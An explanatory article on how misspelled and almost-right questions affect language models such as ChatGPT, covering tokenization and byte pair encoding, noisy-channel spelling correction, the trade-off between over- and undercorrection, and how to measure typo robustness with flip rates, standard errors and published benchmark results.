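# Misspelled and almost-right questions to ChatGPT as a test of how robust language models are

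## How a typed question reaches the model

ChatGPT is a chat service from the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program that OpenAI first trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions. People type those questions quickly and from memory, so many contain mistakes. A robust model gives the same answer when a change in wording doesn't change the meaning, and a different answer when it does.

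*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how typing errors affect language models, gives this example: "Which option best expkains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?" The k in "expkains" replaces the l, which is next to it on the keyboard, and most readers will not notice the slip.

Another user asks about a "general asssembly", with an extra s. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiteToken* that the extra letter can make the software split the word into "ass" and "sembly", the second of which a model has hardly ever encountered by itself.

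A third person asks who wrote *The Old Man and the Lake*, with every word spelled correctly. Ernest Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*, so the person may have misremembered the title, may mean another book, or may be testing the model with a wrong title.

A model can get all of these questions wrong, but for different reasons. The reasons start to differ at the step that turns the typed text into numbers, before the model processes it.

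### Tokens and embeddings

A language model does arithmetic, so it cannot take in letters directly. According to the introduction to *tiktoken*, the software library that converts text for OpenAI's models, they receive "a sequence of numbers" instead. Each number stands for a token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. OpenAI fixes both before it trains the model.

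OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows how GPT-4o mini's tokenizer splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". The model receives these as the numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. Each space is part of the token that follows it. Common words get a token each, while the unusual name "tiktoken" is split into three pieces with no particular meaning. On average, a token covers about four bytes, or about four characters of plain English text.

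These numbers are only labels, so tokens 2212 and 2213 are no more likely to be close in meaning than any other two. The model therefore first uses each number to look up a row in a large table, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes. The row is a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. Training sets these values, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings. The model works with embeddings from then on.

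Spelling gets lost in this exchange. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "dogs". If a tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, it has its own row in the table, and that row doesn't record that the word begins with d, o and g. The model then has to learn how "dog" and "dogs" are related from the way people use them.

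Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, measured how loose such connections can be. They compared the embedding of "assignment" with the combined embedding of its parts, "assign" and "ment", using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.21 for "assignment" and 0.13 for "import", which they compared with "im" and "port".

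Language models can learn spelling from text like any other subject, but they learn it unevenly. In the same 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo was almost perfect at counting how often a letter occurs in a word, but its best score at naming a letter by its position from the end of the word was 52%.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. It starts from the smallest units, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats.

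A toy example shows the whole procedure. Take a text that consists of "rain" five times, "train" four times, "pain" three times and "tail" twice. At the start the vocabulary holds only the seven letters a, i, l, n, p, r and t. Now count the neighbours. The pair a-i occurs in every word, so it has 14 occurrences. The pair i-n has 12, r-a has 9, t-r has 4, p-a has 3, and t-a and i-l have 2 each. The winner is a-i, so "ai" becomes a token. Then the count starts again with "ai" as a single unit. Five rounds go like this:

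| Round | Merge | Occurrences | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + i | 14 | r·ai·n, t·r·ai·n, p·ai·n, t·ai·l |
| 2 | ai + n | 12 | r·ain, t·r·ain, p·ain, t·ai·l |
| 3 | r + ain | 9 | rain, t·rain, p·ain, t·ai·l |
| 4 | t + rain | 4 | rain, train, p·ain, t·ai·l |
| 5 | p + ain | 3 | rain, train, pain, t·ai·l |

This example stops after five rounds, but developers can run more or fewer depending on how large a vocabulary they want. The vocabulary here has twelve tokens: the seven letters plus "ai", "ain", "rain", "train" and "pain". The word "tail" was too rare to get its own token, so it remains split into "t", "ai" and "l".

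The tokenizer cuts new text by splitting it into letters and applying the same merges in the same order. In "train", a and i join first, then n, r and t are added in turn, so the whole word becomes one token.

If a user swaps two letters and types "trian", the tokenizer starts with t, r, i, a, n and finds no a followed by an i to merge. Every later merge needs "ai", so none can happen, and the word stays as five single letters. This is fragmentation, the splitting of a word into more, and less familiar, tokens than its correct spelling would give. Swapping two letters therefore gives the model five numbers, none of which is the number for "train".

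Hitting the t key instead of r turns "train" into "ttain". Here a, i and n do merge, but the letter before them is now t and the vocabulary has no "tain", so the result is "t", "t", "ain". The token "ain" occurred 12 times in the toy text when round 2 created it. After round 5 it never occurs there by itself, because every instance has become part of "rain", "train" or "pain". It is a merge residue, a token left over from building longer ones, as is "sembly" in a real vocabulary.

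If a user leaves the t out of "train", the result is "rain", which is an ordinary word and a single token. The typo doesn't split the word into fragments, but the model still receives the wrong word.

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, showed how typos split words in BERT, an early Google language model whose tokenizer uses a relative of BPE. The tokenizer keeps "nature" as one token, but breaks "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" (for "rather") into "rat" and "hee". Kumar and colleagues blamed these pieces for much of BERT's trouble with typos, because "nat" and "rat" are words with their own meanings, which don't combine into the meaning of the intended word.

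Full-size tokenizers also differ from the toy. They start from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can split any text in any script. Most first divide the text at spaces, so "New York" cannot be a single token, however often people write it. GPT-4's tokenizer also divides long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". OpenAI's library keeps a list of the merged tokens without recording which two pieces made each one. It can therefore merge any neighbouring pair that spells a token on the list, as Sun and colleagues explain, but this would change nothing in the toy example.

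### One string, many possible cuts

The toy vocabulary allows five ways to cut "train": "train", "t|rain", "t|r|ain", "t|r|ai|n" and "t|r|a|i|n". The tokenizer always returns the first, because it applies the merges in the same order every time. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of " cat", which a real vocabulary can keep whole, cut into a space and "cat", or cut into a space, "c" and "at". The number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a typed question of ordinary length has an enormous number of them.

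Researchers call the cut that the tokenizer returns canonical, and developers train their models almost only on canonical cuts. Language models in effect treat the canonical cut as "equivalent to the text itself", in the words of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024). Exceptions include the small experimental models in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), which learned from text with randomly varied cuts.

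Models perform worse when a question is cut in an unfamiliar way, but how much worse depends heavily on the model. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on ordinary, correctly spelled questions cut into pieces in randomly chosen ways. Across 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, while OLMo-2, the weakest of the three, kept 73.1%.

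Such experiments are useful because they change only one thing. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares the canonical cut, random cuts and a letter-by-letter cut of the same string, so any difference in the answers must come from the cutting. A typing error changes both the letters and the cut. The misspelled word still gets its canonical cut, which for "trian" in the toy tokenizer is always "t", "r", "i", "a", "n". If the training text contains that misspelling, the model has been trained on those five tokens in that order. But people can misspell a word in very many ways, and most of the resulting sequences are rare in the training text or absent from it.

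### OpenAI's tokenizers

OpenAI has moved to larger vocabularies over the years. The source code of its library, hosted as a copy on the website Glama, gives the sizes of the two oldest vocabularies in the table and numbers the tokens of cl100k_base up to 100,276. For the newest, docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation of an independent version of the library, lists 199,998 regular tokens and two special ones.

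| Tokenizer | OpenAI models | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| r50k_base | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 50,257 |
| p50k_base | Codex, text-davinci-002 and 003 | 50,281 |
| cl100k_base | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | about 100,000 |
| o200k_base | GPT-4o to GPT-5.6, o1, o3, o4-mini | about 200,000 |

The last row of models comes from a later version of the same documentation, docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, which does not cover models after GPT-5.6. According to docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models use the same merges and differ only in their special tokens, which mark things like the end of a text.

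If the list is right, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 use the same tokenizer, so any gain in handling typos between them came from something else. The tokenizer did change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so those two models may well have split the same typo into different tokens.

A larger vocabulary can split a word less neatly than a smaller one. The 50,000-token vocabularies split "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five tokens, including the whole word "establishment". The 200,000-token vocabulary, o200k_base, splits it into six, including "est" and "ablishment". Sun and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the English tokens in o200k_base are merge residues.

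### What the three questions look like as tokens

Typing errors like "expkains" usually fragment the word. Zhu and colleagues altered one word in ten in a set of school mathematics problems and counted the tokens that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, received. The average problem grew from 59 tokens to 62, and in one bad case a problem grew from 48 to 63. Inserting harmless filler such as "um" or "you know" raised the average slightly more, to 63, but left the original words intact, with a fragmentation score of 0.01 compared with 0.08 for the typos.

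A typo usually splits a word into more tokens, but there are exceptions. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a very common typo such as "teh" can have its own token if the tokenizer's training text came from the web. In Kumar and colleagues' BERT example, "abd" for "and" was also a single token. A mistyped digit turns one valid number into another, so there is no misspelled word to split. Some slips also produce real words, like "form" for "from".

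Typos can produce odd endings like "sembly", but so can correctly spelled words. Sun and colleagues show that the full stop in ".assembly" is enough to split it into ".as" and "sembly". *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that the tokenizer of Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini may cut even an ordinary word like "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". It also finds that models generally do better on texts in which no word breaks. This is hard to interpret, because texts with broken words also have rarer words, which may be harder for other reasons. Whenever "unhappiness" came up in a model's training, the pieces "unh", "app" and "iness" appeared in that order. The sequence "ass" and "sembly" appeared much less often, and "sembly" seldom appeared anywhere else.

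*The Old Man and the Lake* is a near miss, meaning correctly spelled wording that closely resembles something well known but differs in a way that matters. Its words are common, so each normally gets its own token, and "Lake" is no more likely to be split than "Sea". As a control, Zhu and colleagues replaced words with real words that sound alike, the kind of mistake speech recognition makes, and measured no fragmentation. Accuracy also stayed close to normal, though they measured it on only 100 questions with one model. They conclude that fragmentation is "necessary but not sufficient" for the damage.

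That reading is fair for the noise they tested, but it doesn't hold for almost-right questions in general, because models also make mistakes on text whose words are all intact. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of a list of words. It got 97% right when the answer was a likely English sentence and 53% when the answer was an unlikely one. In another task, GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, in a sentence of real words that made no sense. It turned "It few with it" into "It flew with a few", then rearranged the rest into something closer to English.

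McCoy and colleagues trace this to training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text, and they list sensitivity to tokenization as a separate effect. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and newer ones would have to be tested to see whether they still do this, but the distinction holds either way. If a model answers "Hemingway" to the question about the lake and mentions no discrepancy, a better tokenizer would not have helped, because the model already received the right token for "Lake".

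## When to correct a question and when to take it literally

A robust chat model has to correct some questions and take others literally. It should read "expkains" as "explains", but it shouldn't assume that someone asking for the capital of Australia meant Austria and answer "Vienna".

A model undercorrects when it fails to recover the word a person meant from a slip, and overcorrects when it treats a real difference in wording as a slip. If it answers "Hemingway" to the question about *The Old Man and the Lake*, it has the right author if the person misremembered the title, but it has overcorrected if the person meant another book. The typed words are the same in both cases, so no model can be right every time from those words alone.

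A model can also notice a mistake but replace it with the wrong word. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), a benchmark for turning informal spelling into standard spelling, counts this error separately, and it was the most common kind among the language models tested. This report classes it as undercorrection because the model still fails to recover the intended word.

### Why reducing one failure can increase the other

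The simplest way to catch more slips is to change more of everything. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, deliberately made GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, do this in a test of grammar correction. They removed an instruction to preserve sentence structure as far as possible and told the model to find as many errors as it could. Recall, the share of the real errors that the model fixed, rose from 51.7% to 54.8%. Precision, the share of its changes that were right, fell from 52.8% to 48.2%. The new prompt therefore reduced undercorrection (low recall) but increased overcorrection (low precision).

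The trade-off also works in reverse, and with newer models. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When simply asked to fix the errors, the models rewrote too much. Telling them to make only minimal edits lowered recall by 6 to 22 points, but it improved the combined score, which gives precision more weight, for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. Adding eight worked examples restored part of the lost recall in six of the seven models and raised most of the combined scores further. So the trade-off isn't fixed, and a model given more information about what counts as an error can do better overall.

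The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a program that reads handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, a mathematical proof guaranteed that no change below a certain size could alter the program's answer. The researchers then altered images by hand, staying below that size, until people saw a different digit. The program agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images, because it ignored small changes even when they turned one digit into another.

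Counting changed letters causes the same problem in text. "Rain" is one letter away from "train", while the obvious typo "trian" has two letters out of place. A model that ignored all one-letter differences would confuse "rain" with "train" and still fail to read "trian" as "train". Tramèr and colleagues prove that a better measure of distance can't easily fix this, because building one that always puts inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers is as hard as solving the whole task perfectly.

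### The noisy-channel model

The noisy-channel model replaces the count of changed letters with two probabilities. It treats the typed text as a message that has come through an unreliable channel, such as a pair of hurried hands:

P(meant | typed) ∝ P(typed | meant) × P(meant)

The left side is the probability that the person meant a particular word, given what they typed. P(typed | meant) is the probability that someone who meant that word would type this string. P(meant) is the probability of the word before looking at the typed string, judged from the rest of the sentence and the situation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the product gives each candidate word a score, and dividing the scores by their sum gives probabilities.

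*An Improved Error Model for Noisy Channel Spelling Correction* traces the model to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990) applied it to spelling in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*. Church and Gale (1991) described their program in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*. It took a word that a spelling checker had rejected, listed every known word that was one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap away, and scored each with the formula. For "acress" the candidates were "actress", "cress", "caress", "access", "across" and "acres". The probabilities came from Associated Press news reports, which supplied about a million words and 500 typos a week.

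Researchers who study human reading and listening use the same formula. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, credit it to Levy (2008) and Gibson and colleagues (2013), and illustrate it with the sentence "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Its literal meaning is that the candle receives the daughter. People often understand it as "the mother gave the candle to the daughter", because dropping a short word is a common error and giving someone a candle is a common event.

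People also seem to know which errors are common. In *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, Qian and Levy (2026) asked English speakers to correct sentences like "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed". The writer may have meant "gifts", which is one letter away from "gift", or "is", which looks less like "are". But speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun, and the participants' corrections reflected both this and how plausible each meaning was.

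### "A penguin is not a whay"

One user reportedly typed "A penguin is not a whay" to OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The writer meant "what", as in a quiz question, and the model took the word as "whale". The formula shows how a reader could reasonably do the same. The figures here are invented:

| Word meant | Chance of typing "whay" for it | Chance of meaning it here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
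| whale | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |

Someone typing "what" is a hundred times more likely to produce "whay" than someone typing "whale", because y is next to t on the keyboard and turning "whale" into "whay" takes two errors. But few people end a statement with "a what", and a sentence about what a penguin is not could easily end in "whale". If this context makes "whale" 500 times likelier than "what", the combined odds are five to one in favour of "whale", which is a probability of 83% if these are the only two candidates.

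The result depends heavily on the situation. If the user had just asked for help with a quiz, and this raised the chance of "what" from 0.0001 to 0.001, its product would be 0.00001. "What" would then be twice as likely as the alternative, even with the same typo.

The formula describes the task, and a language model could reach similar answers without multiplying these probabilities. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on sentences like the one about the candle. ChatGPT interpreted 92% of the implausible sentences of that form non-literally, and a smaller share of those in which the likely error was an extra "to". People show the same pattern, but the similarity is evidence only about ChatGPT's behaviour. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found that small models trained only on clean sequences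 could still recover from corrupted ones, so the ability doesn't require anyone to build in a model of typing errors.

The penguin case is a single reported answer, so it can't establish how often GPT-5.3 makes this mistake, or that the mistake has anything to do with whales being a familiar contrast to penguins.

The formula does help explain the trade-off between the two failures. The more typing errors a reader expects, the more they rely on what people usually mean rather than on the letters typed. In an illustration by Wu and Cai, the wording favours the literal reading by about seventy to one when the listener trusts it, but by only about four to one when trust is low. They also cite an experiment in which listeners "repaired" implausible sentences more often when the speaker had a foreign accent. By the same logic, a model that treats typing errors as likely will correct more slips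 but also override more questions that are odd on purpose.

Distraction may have a similar effect. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models that had to do arithmetic while reading more often mistook implausible sentences for plausible ones. They made the most errors in the 30-digit condition.

### What a fair test needs

A model that turned every question into the nearest familiar one would get top marks on a benchmark made up only of typos. A fair test therefore needs two sets of question pairs. In one set, the two questions differ by a slip and have the same right answer, as with "explains" and "expkains". In the other, the difference changes the right answer, as with the capitals of Austria and Australia.

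People then have to check the changed questions, because the person who made a change is a poor judge of its effect. When Tramèr and colleagues used automatic methods to turn images of one digit into another, people saw a new digit in only 21% to 55% of cases, depending on the method. The team counted a change as successful only if 70% of the judges agreed on the new label, and it allowed for images that nobody could label. Researchers testing typos can likewise show each changed question to people who haven't seen the original, and drop it if they can't agree on an answer. These people should see the whole question, because Church and Gale found their human judges "extremely reluctant" to choose a correction without context, and much more comfortable with a line or two of it.

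The tester also has to record which model answered, and when. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that companies update models without changing their names. Park and colleagues couldn't repeat earlier work on one version of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they used a later one. Kaplan also recommends reporting whether a model reasons step by step before it answers, because switching this off considerably changed the same model's results.

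Finally, each question needs more than one run. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in line with those probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

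#### Flip rate and standard error

The flip rate is the share of questions answered correctly in their clean form that are answered wrongly once changed. If n is the number of questions that the model gets right in clean form, and b is the number of those that it gets wrong after the change, then:

flip rate f = b / n

standard error of f = √( f × (1 − f) / n )

The standard error indicates how much the score would typically vary with a different but comparable set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for any score based on answers marked right or wrong, and calculates the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

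Take an invented test in which a model answers 500 questions, each once in clean form and once with a typo:

| | Right with typo | Wrong with typo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 352 | 48 | 400 |
| Wrong when clean | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 370 | 130 | 500 |

The flip rate is 48 / 400, or 12%. Its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 15%.

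Accuracy fell only from 80% to 74% because 18 questions that went from wrong to right offset some of those that went from right to wrong. A report that gives only the drop in accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

Some of the 48 flips would have happened without any typo, so counting them all would overstate the damage from typos. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares a model with itself. Here the tester would ask the 400 clean questions again. If 20 answers that were right the first time are now wrong, then 5% flip by chance, and typos account for about 7 of the 12 percentage points.

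Testers can use the same flip rate for pairs in which the answer should change, as long as they score each changed question against its new answer. Answering "Vienna" for the capital of both Austria and Australia then counts as a flip. A good model has low flip rates on both sets. A low rate on typos but a high rate on real differences suggests that the model overcorrects.

To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the tester should compare the two forms question by question. With d as the score on the changed form minus the score on the clean form, and N as the number of pairs:

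standard error of the mean difference = √( variance of d / N )

In the invented test, this gives 1.6 points for the 6-point fall. Treating the clean and changed questions as two unrelated tests would give 2.7 points, because it ignores that a hard question is usually hard in both forms.

Averaging repeated answers to each question also reduces the variance (the square of the standard error). In an example by Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models on single answers without pairing can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing and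 averaging together lower this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller advises against making the model less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how freely it picks less likely tokens, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

The simple formulas also assume that the questions are independent, which ten misspellings of one question are not. Miller found that ignoring such groups can shrink the standard error to a third of its correct size. Kaplan, who uses six wordings of each question, treats the original question as the unit of analysis.

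### Asking, or stating the assumed meaning

Besides correcting a question silently or taking it literally, a model can ask what the person meant, or state an assumption and answer: "Assuming you meant *The Old Man and the Sea*, the author is Ernest Hemingway." Stating the assumption takes only a few extra words, and the person can see at once if the guess was wrong.

Whether to ask what the user meant depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. With the invented penguin figures, guessing "whale" is wrong one time in six, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong answer would be more than six times as bad for the user as the delay. That is unlikely for a remark about penguins, but it could easily be true of a mistyped drug name.

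Scoring rules often don't allow for such replies. In Kaplan's tests of how models behave, hedged and conditional answers count as failures. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, repeated the run in a new chat whenever a chatbot refused to give a score or broke the required format. Both rules suit what those studies measure, but in a test of almost-right questions, Kaplan's would count a sensible "Did you mean...?" as a failure and Vasilyev's would discard it.

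A better scheme would record separately whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly, stated its assumption or asked for clarification. It would also count how often the model asks for clarification of questions without errors, since a model that always asked would never guess but would be tiresome to use.

### What a screenshot can show

A genuine, complete screenshot of a conversation shows that ChatGPT gave a certain answer at least once. That is enough to disprove a claim that such a failure never happens, and it can give researchers something to test. It doesn't show how common the failure is.

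If a model gets a question wrong 1% of the time and 1,000 people ask it, about ten will see a wrong answer they can post. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that people often ask such questions hoping for an absurd answer and are disappointed by a correct one. The screenshots that circulate are therefore a selected sample, and Sarkar advises researchers not to use them to motivate their work.

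A screenshot of the right answer also proves little, because a model that gets a question wrong one time in five will still answer it correctly 80% of the time. Even 20 correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

The model may also have changed between the two attempts. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to delusional users. They found that behaviour under one model name had reversed within two months when tested through the API, which other software uses to send questions to a model. They also found large differences between the API and the ordinary chat window, so a researcher who tries to reproduce a screenshot through the API may not be testing what the user saw.

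Vasilyev put the same questions to the chat versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. During that month, three changes to the services shifted the answers, with little or no sign of the changes on the screen. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. Vasilyev didn't test ChatGPT, but its users can't be sure either that the service stays the same from day to day.

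Routing adds to the problem because a chat service can send different questions to different models or settings. Vasilyev notes that users control neither the routing nor the model version. Two people who type the same words on the same afternoon may not be using the same model. Earlier messages can also affect an answer, and a screenshot may leave them out, so Vasilyev used temporary chats, as did Kirgis and colleagues.

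To check the penguin report, someone would need the exact wording, the date, the model name and any earlier messages, and would have to ask the question many times in new chats. If GPT-5.3 has changed or is no longer available, it may be impossible to measure the original failure rate.

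## How much typing errors cost in accuracy

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Kumar and colleagues found that typos caused BERT considerable trouble. *PromptRobust*, a 2023 benchmark, extended such tests to ChatGPT. Typos and other minor errors caused losses of roughly 20% to 33% in its tests, according to Lou and Shin (2026) in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. In 2024, Gan and colleagues tested reasoning problems, where a few typos lowered scores substantially, according to Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*.

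The 2023 and 2024 figures are close to a worst case, because both projects used adversarial typos, which a program chooses because they lower the model's accuracy. The typos people ordinarily make can fall in unimportant words as easily as in important ones, so most later studies pick the words to misspell at random.

### Random typos in four kinds of question

Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests in English. They tested Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5, using open versions with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the team repeated the procedure with three random selections. The models always gave their most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness between runs.

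For each question, a program picked 10% of the words and altered one character in each. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and a swap typo exchanges two adjacent characters. As a control, the program inserted filler such as "um" instead. Averaged over the four models, the percentages of right answers were:

| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swap typos | Filler |
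|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 86 | 77 | 79 | 86 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 80 | 63 | 63 | 79 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 62 | 48 | 47 | 62 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69 | 56 | 44 | 68 |

Filler barely lowered accuracy, so extra length doesn't explain the losses from typos. Swap typos did the most damage in mathematics. Qwen3.5, the best of the four models in that subject, fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard noise and to 56.9% with swaps, but scored 84.0% with filler.

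Averaged over all four benchmarks, keyboard noise lowered accuracy from 74% to 66% when it affected one word in twenty, to 61% at one in ten, and to below 40% at three in ten. At that last rate, the models scored between 45% and 51% on PIQA, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%. Zhu and colleagues describe such typos as transparent to human readers, but they report no test of this with people.

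The same paper also contains much smaller losses. It measures Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, with 10% of words changed, in several separate experiments, and the results differ widely:

| Experiment | Questions | Points lost to keyboard noise | Points lost to swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1,000 | 18 | 28 |
| Comparison with padding of equal length | 500 | 5 | 1 |
| Test of spelling repairs | 100 | 16 | 14 |
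| Two tests that altered the model's internal workings | 100 each | 38 | 34 |

A score from 100 questions is easily off by several points, so chance can explain part of the spread, but not the difference between a loss of 5 points and one of 38. Zhu and colleagues say that their repair experiments used different questions and prompt templates. They don't explain why the first two rows are so far apart, even though both rest on large samples and start from nearly the same clean score. Typing errors consistently lower accuracy, but the size of the loss evidently depends on details of the set-up.

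### GPT-4o and GPT-5.4

Zhu and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They ran GPT-5.4 twice, once with its built-in reasoning switched off and once with it set to high, so that the model worked through each problem before answering. These tests used only 100 questions per benchmark. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, keyboard | GPT-4o, swap | GPT-5.4, keyboard | GPT-5.4, swap | GPT-5.4 reasoning, keyboard | GPT-5.4 reasoning, swap |
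|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −8 | −5 | −11 | −1 | −19 | −3 |
| PIQA | −14 | 0 | −16 | −7 | −8 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −1 | −6 | +3 | −23 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −18 | −4 | −15 | −9 | −23 |
| Average | −8.0 | −6.0 | −9.3 | −5.0 | −14.7 | −8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the damage from typos worse. This would be important if it held up, because companies usually present reasoning as a way to get more reliable answers. But the evidence is the difference between a loss of 14.7 points and one of 9.3, and the HellaSwag score in the same table rises by 3 points when typos are added, which shows how noisy results from 100 questions can be.

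The standard error of that difference follows from the formula in the previous section. Each average rests on 400 answers, and four averages are involved, a clean and a noisy one for each mode:

√[(0.908 × 0.092 + 0.815 × 0.185 + 0.905 × 0.095 + 0.758 × 0.242) / 400] ≈ 0.035

The gap, 5.5 points before rounding, is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If reasoning made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

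This calculation treats the four sets of answers as independent, which overstates the uncertainty if the questions were the same. A paired comparison needs the individual answers, but the totals allow a rough estimate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 went from 363 right answers to 326, and with reasoning from 362 to 303. If no typo ever turned a wrong answer into a right one, the gap between the two drops would be about 2.4 standard errors. If 15 typos did so in each mode, it would be about 1.8. Both figures would be higher if the two modes tended to fail on the same questions. The published numbers are therefore not enough to tell whether the gap passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

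Other results are also inconclusive about whether reasoning reduces the accuracy lost to typos. On PIQA, GPT-5.4 lost half as much with reasoning as without. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its average loss from keyboard noise on the three benchmarks other than mathematics fell from 9.7 points to 5.7. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a much larger test, in Korean, that points the other way. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of all four main models, with and without typos, but in three of them it raised the score on clean questions more, so the loss from typos grew. One model lost 3.3 points to transposed letters when it answered directly and 5.0 when it reasoned, although it still got more of the misspelled questions right by reasoning. Reasoning clearly doesn't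 eliminate the loss from typos, but the claim that it makes GPT-5.4 worse needs a bigger sample.

### When a typo changes the problem

Suppose a swap typo in a mathematics problem changes the number of loaves a baker sold from 15 to 51. If a model correctly solves the problem for 51 loaves, the benchmark will mark it wrong because it still uses the answer for 15. This question belongs in the previous section's set of questions whose answers should change.

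Zhu and colleagues define their perturbations as changes that preserve the meaning, but the paper doesn't mention exempting digits. Among problems that a model had solved in clean form, the flip rate under swap typos was 0.77 when a typo altered a number and 0.33 when none did. Once their analysis included this factor, no other factor predicted the flips. They also note that after a number is altered, nothing in the text reveals the original.

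The share of the loss due to altered numbers depends on how often typos hit numbers, which the paper doesn't report. For example, if each problem has three numbers that a swap can alter and each word has a 10% chance of being changed, at least one number changes in 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the problems. The overall flip rate would then be 0.27 × 0.77 + 0.73 × 0.33, or about 45%. Excluding the problems with altered numbers would lower it to 33%, which is still a serious failure rate for small models.

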